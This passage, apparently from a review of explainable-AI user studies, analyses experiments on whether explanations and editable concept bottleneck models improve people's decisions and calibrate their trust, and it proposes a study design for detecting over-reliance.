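| Fault-lines chosen with a model of the user | 72.1 | 74.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the fault-lines. The model of the user adds only three or four points, a small difference for groups this size. If all eight test images count equally, one answer changes a person's score by 12.5 points, so the standard deviation of 1.1 points reported for the best non-expert group is too small to be the spread between people. On a newer network, ResNet-50, a group of only four non-experts scored 58.3% with the full method.

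The scores also do not match the definition of justified trust. Akula and colleagues define it as the sum of the positive and negative percentages, so guessing would score about 100%. But they list random guessing at 6.6%, or about one in 15, which fits a test where people name the network's answer. The experiment therefore measured how well people predicted the network's output, but not whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

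Satisfaction again did not match performance. Non-experts rated CAM slightly more useful than CVE, at 3.6 and 3.1 out of 9, but those who had seen CVE predicted the network's answers more than twice as well as those who had seen CAM.

### Explanations that don't fit the answer

Analysts need an accurate picture of the system, but they also have to reach their own conclusions about what a video shows. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied a simple version of this task in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*. They work at the University of Florida and the University of Texas at Dallas, where another of DARPA's teams was based. Their system answers yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. A neural network labels the actions, objects and locations in each frame, and a probabilistic model combines the labels over time. The explanation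 marks the relevant stretches of video, gives a score for each label and lists the three most likely combinations.

Online workers answered 20 questions in one of four conditions: with only the video, with the video and the system's answer, with both of these plus the real explanation, or with both plus an explanation taken from a different question. The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right on 16. People with mismatched explanations performed significantly worse, and agreed with the system less often, than people with real explanations or none.

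The mismatch was extreme because the researchers made sure the borrowed explanations didn't happen to point to helpful parts of the video. A concept bottleneck model does compute its answer from the displayed concepts, but leakage can still make the display misleading. A screen that shows "striped chest: yes" hides the concept's exact decimal score, which may decide the answer.

An explanation can also be faithful to the system and still make no sense to people. In an earlier experiment with a simulated image classifier, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw meaningless explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, compared with people who saw sensible explanations or none. An and-or graph with unnamed nodes could likewise lead users to underestimate an accurate system.

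Nourani and colleagues report that, in another of their studies, the order in which people saw a system's right and wrong answers affected their understanding and performance more than explanations did. Someone who sees two errors in the first five cases may therefore judge a system differently from someone who sees the same errors at the end.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

The largest tests of concept bottleneck models as decision aids are two 2026 studies by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided whether birds were Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. The researchers chose emails as a familiar task with rather subjective concepts, such as "time pressure", and sparrows as an unfamiliar task with visible concepts, such as "striped chest".

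People in one group worked alone, a second group saw the model's answer, a third saw the answer with six concepts, and a fourth could also switch the concepts on and off. Everyone judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong, and nobody learned whether their decisions were correct. The table gives each group's average accuracy.

| Support | Emails, % | Sparrows, % |
|---|---|---|
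| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group with only the answer did not. But neither group with concepts differed significantly from the group with only the answer (p = 1 for readable concepts and p = 0.637 for editable ones, after correction for multiple tests).

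The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so the best groups beat it by about three points. In the email study, the model's usual accuracy was 92.3%, but the researchers deliberately included more of its errors. In everyday use, a person checking the model would have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule a correct answer.

Concepts did help people resist the email model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who could read the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). The sparrow study did not replicate this result. The first three figures in the last column of the next table are estimates calculated from the published averages, and rounding could put them off by up to five points.

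| Support | Sparrows the model got right, % | Sparrows the model got wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | about 69 |
| Answer only | 85 | about 55 |
| Answer and concepts | 90 | about 50 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 89 | 60 |

Every kind of support helped when the model was right and appears to have hurt when it was wrong. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, but each person saw only two of the model's errors, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

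### Who edits the concepts

People were more likely to edit wrongly detected concepts than correctly detected ones. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. But they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged, and about a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows).

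When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, average accuracy in the editable sparrow group rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% of the answer-only group (p = 0.049). On sparrows the model got wrong, the editors were right 65% of the time. In the email study, the same exclusion did not change the conclusions.

The obvious objection is that people who chose to edit were probably more careful, and might have done better with any kind of support. The answer-only group still included its careless members, because it had no editing feature to identify them by. Bogani and colleagues accept that this self-selection may explain part of the gain, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because excluding non-editors from the email study produced no comparable improvement.

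That reply is plausible but not conclusive. Being careful may have helped people little with emails, which everybody knows how to read, but more with birds they had never seen before. The p-value of 0.049 is also barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. People were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they edited a concept and 79% of the others, but they chose when to edit, and may have done so for birds whose features were easy to see.

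Uneven exclusions could also make the concepts look less useful than they are. The researchers excluded 38% of the people recruited for the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed one, 130 were in the unaided group, 38 in the answer-only group, 19 in the readable group and nine in the editable group. If the checks removed careless people, those left in the unaided and answer-only groups were unusually careful, which would raise those groups' scores. Bogani and colleagues suggest instead that unaided participants weren't used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions in the checks.

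### When concepts are likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and users actively work with them. The results fit these conditions. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the test items, and their labels agreed 90% of the time for sparrows but only 74% for emails. Users are unlikely to correct "operational tone" reliably if the researchers themselves disagree about it.

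But the sparrow task was both less familiar and more objective than the email task, so we can't tell from the studies which difference mattered. Correcting the concepts could also improve accuracy much more on sparrows than on typical emails. Replacing the email model's own concept values with the dataset's true values raised its accuracy on test emails from 92.3% to 93%. The same change raised the sparrow model's accuracy on 59 test birds from 81.4% to 100%, partly because the bird data gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. The difference in possible improvement alone might explain why editing seemed to help only with sparrows.

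Wrong concepts may lead people to reject a model's correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could only read the concepts tended to reject more correct answers as the number of wrong concepts rose. People who could edit the concepts did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042). One explanation is that people who can fix a wrong concept see that the answer stays the same, while people who can only read it have to guess whether the answer would change. No bird had more than two wrong concepts, so this needs a larger test.

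Editing did not increase trust in the model. In both studies, people who had edited concepts were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system could outperform a human novice, although overall trust ratings did not differ significantly. Their doubt could be a reasonable or an unfair reaction to seeing the model's mistakes, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

### Card players and dermatologists

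Furby and colleagues compared lay users with experts. In the lay study, 104 people in eight groups each played 15 games of Blackjack, with a model's advice in all but the first. The models' concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other, which was trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, did so 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often players made the best move, according to a standard strategy guide.

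| Support | Accurate model, % | Inaccurate model, % |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Editable concepts, player never edited | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Editable concepts, player edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Players who could read the concepts did better than those who saw only the move (p = 0.042, one-tailed). A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Editing made no significant difference. Of the 52 players who could edit in the full study, only 23 did, and they may have differed from the others in skill or interest, as in the sparrow study. The pattern in the last two rows makes sense, because people have more to correct when the model is inaccurate, but each row describes only a few players.

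In the expert study, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. On images where the experts edited nothing, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. On images where they did edit, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time, which is closer to its 70% accuracy.

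However, agreeing with a model at the right rate doesn't show that the trust is justified. If a model gets seven of ten answers right, a doctor who agrees with seven may still be accepting all three errors. The experts may also have edited those images because they already disagreed with the model. Their accuracy was almost the same whether they used the editing feature (78.6%) or not (78.0%). The study had no group that worked without the model or saw only its answers, so it can't show whether the model helped these experts.

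The experts seemed to use edits to explore how the model worked as well as to correct it. Of their 93 edits, 45 set a concept to an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly. Only 14 edits changed the model's answer. In both studies, edits often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's answers. Furby and colleagues suspect that this is because people and models rely on different concepts. Some of the final values may also have been left over from exploring, so an interface should let users mark which edits they mean as corrections.

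People can correct concepts better when the concepts describe them. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a document recommender in which users edited the concepts in their own profiles and recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Users are the best authority on their own interests, as the commander is on the priorities in the scout game, but nobody has the same authority over what a skin lesion shows.

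### A study design that can find over-reliance

The four groups used by Bogani and colleagues are a good basis for new studies, because each comparison isolates one effect.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answer only against unaided | The effect of advice |
| Readable concepts against answer only | The effect of seeing the concepts |
| Editable concepts against readable ones | The effect of being able to change them |
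| Each group against the system alone | Whether the person adds anything |

Researchers should assign people to these groups at random and keep people who make no edits in the main analysis. Careful people may be more likely to edit, so researchers could add a fifth group whose members must confirm or change every concept before they decide. If that group decides better than the readable group, self-selection cannot explain the difference.

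The number of system errors each person sees matters as much as the number of people. With 85 people per group and two errors each, a study collects 170 decisions per group on cases the system gets wrong. If the groups' true accuracies on those cases are 55% and 65%, the study has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. With six errors each, the chance rises to about 90%. Both estimates assume that all answers are independent, so the real chances are somewhat lower. A set of 30 cases with six errors keeps the system's accuracy at 80%, and varying the positions of the errors prevents first impressions from favouring one group.

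The errors in the study should also have different causes. A person can correct the list when the model misses a stripe, but can't fix an error caused by a concept that isn't on the list. A study that includes only detection errors would make editing look more useful than it is.

After the main task, participants should see new cases without the system's output and predict whether it will get each one right. Their predictions directly measure positive and negative justified trust. Asking them separately to name the system's answer would show whether they can predict what it will say but can't tell when it will be wrong.

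Studies need more errors than most systems make in practice, so researchers should adjust the results to the error rate e that they expect in use:

accuracy in use = (1 − e) × accuracy when the system is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong

In the editable sparrow group, people were right on 89% of the birds the model got right and 60% of those it got wrong. If they behaved the same way with a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, their accuracy would be about 88%, compared with 95% for the model alone. People might overrule such a reliable model less often, but a developer would have to test that before letting them override its answers.
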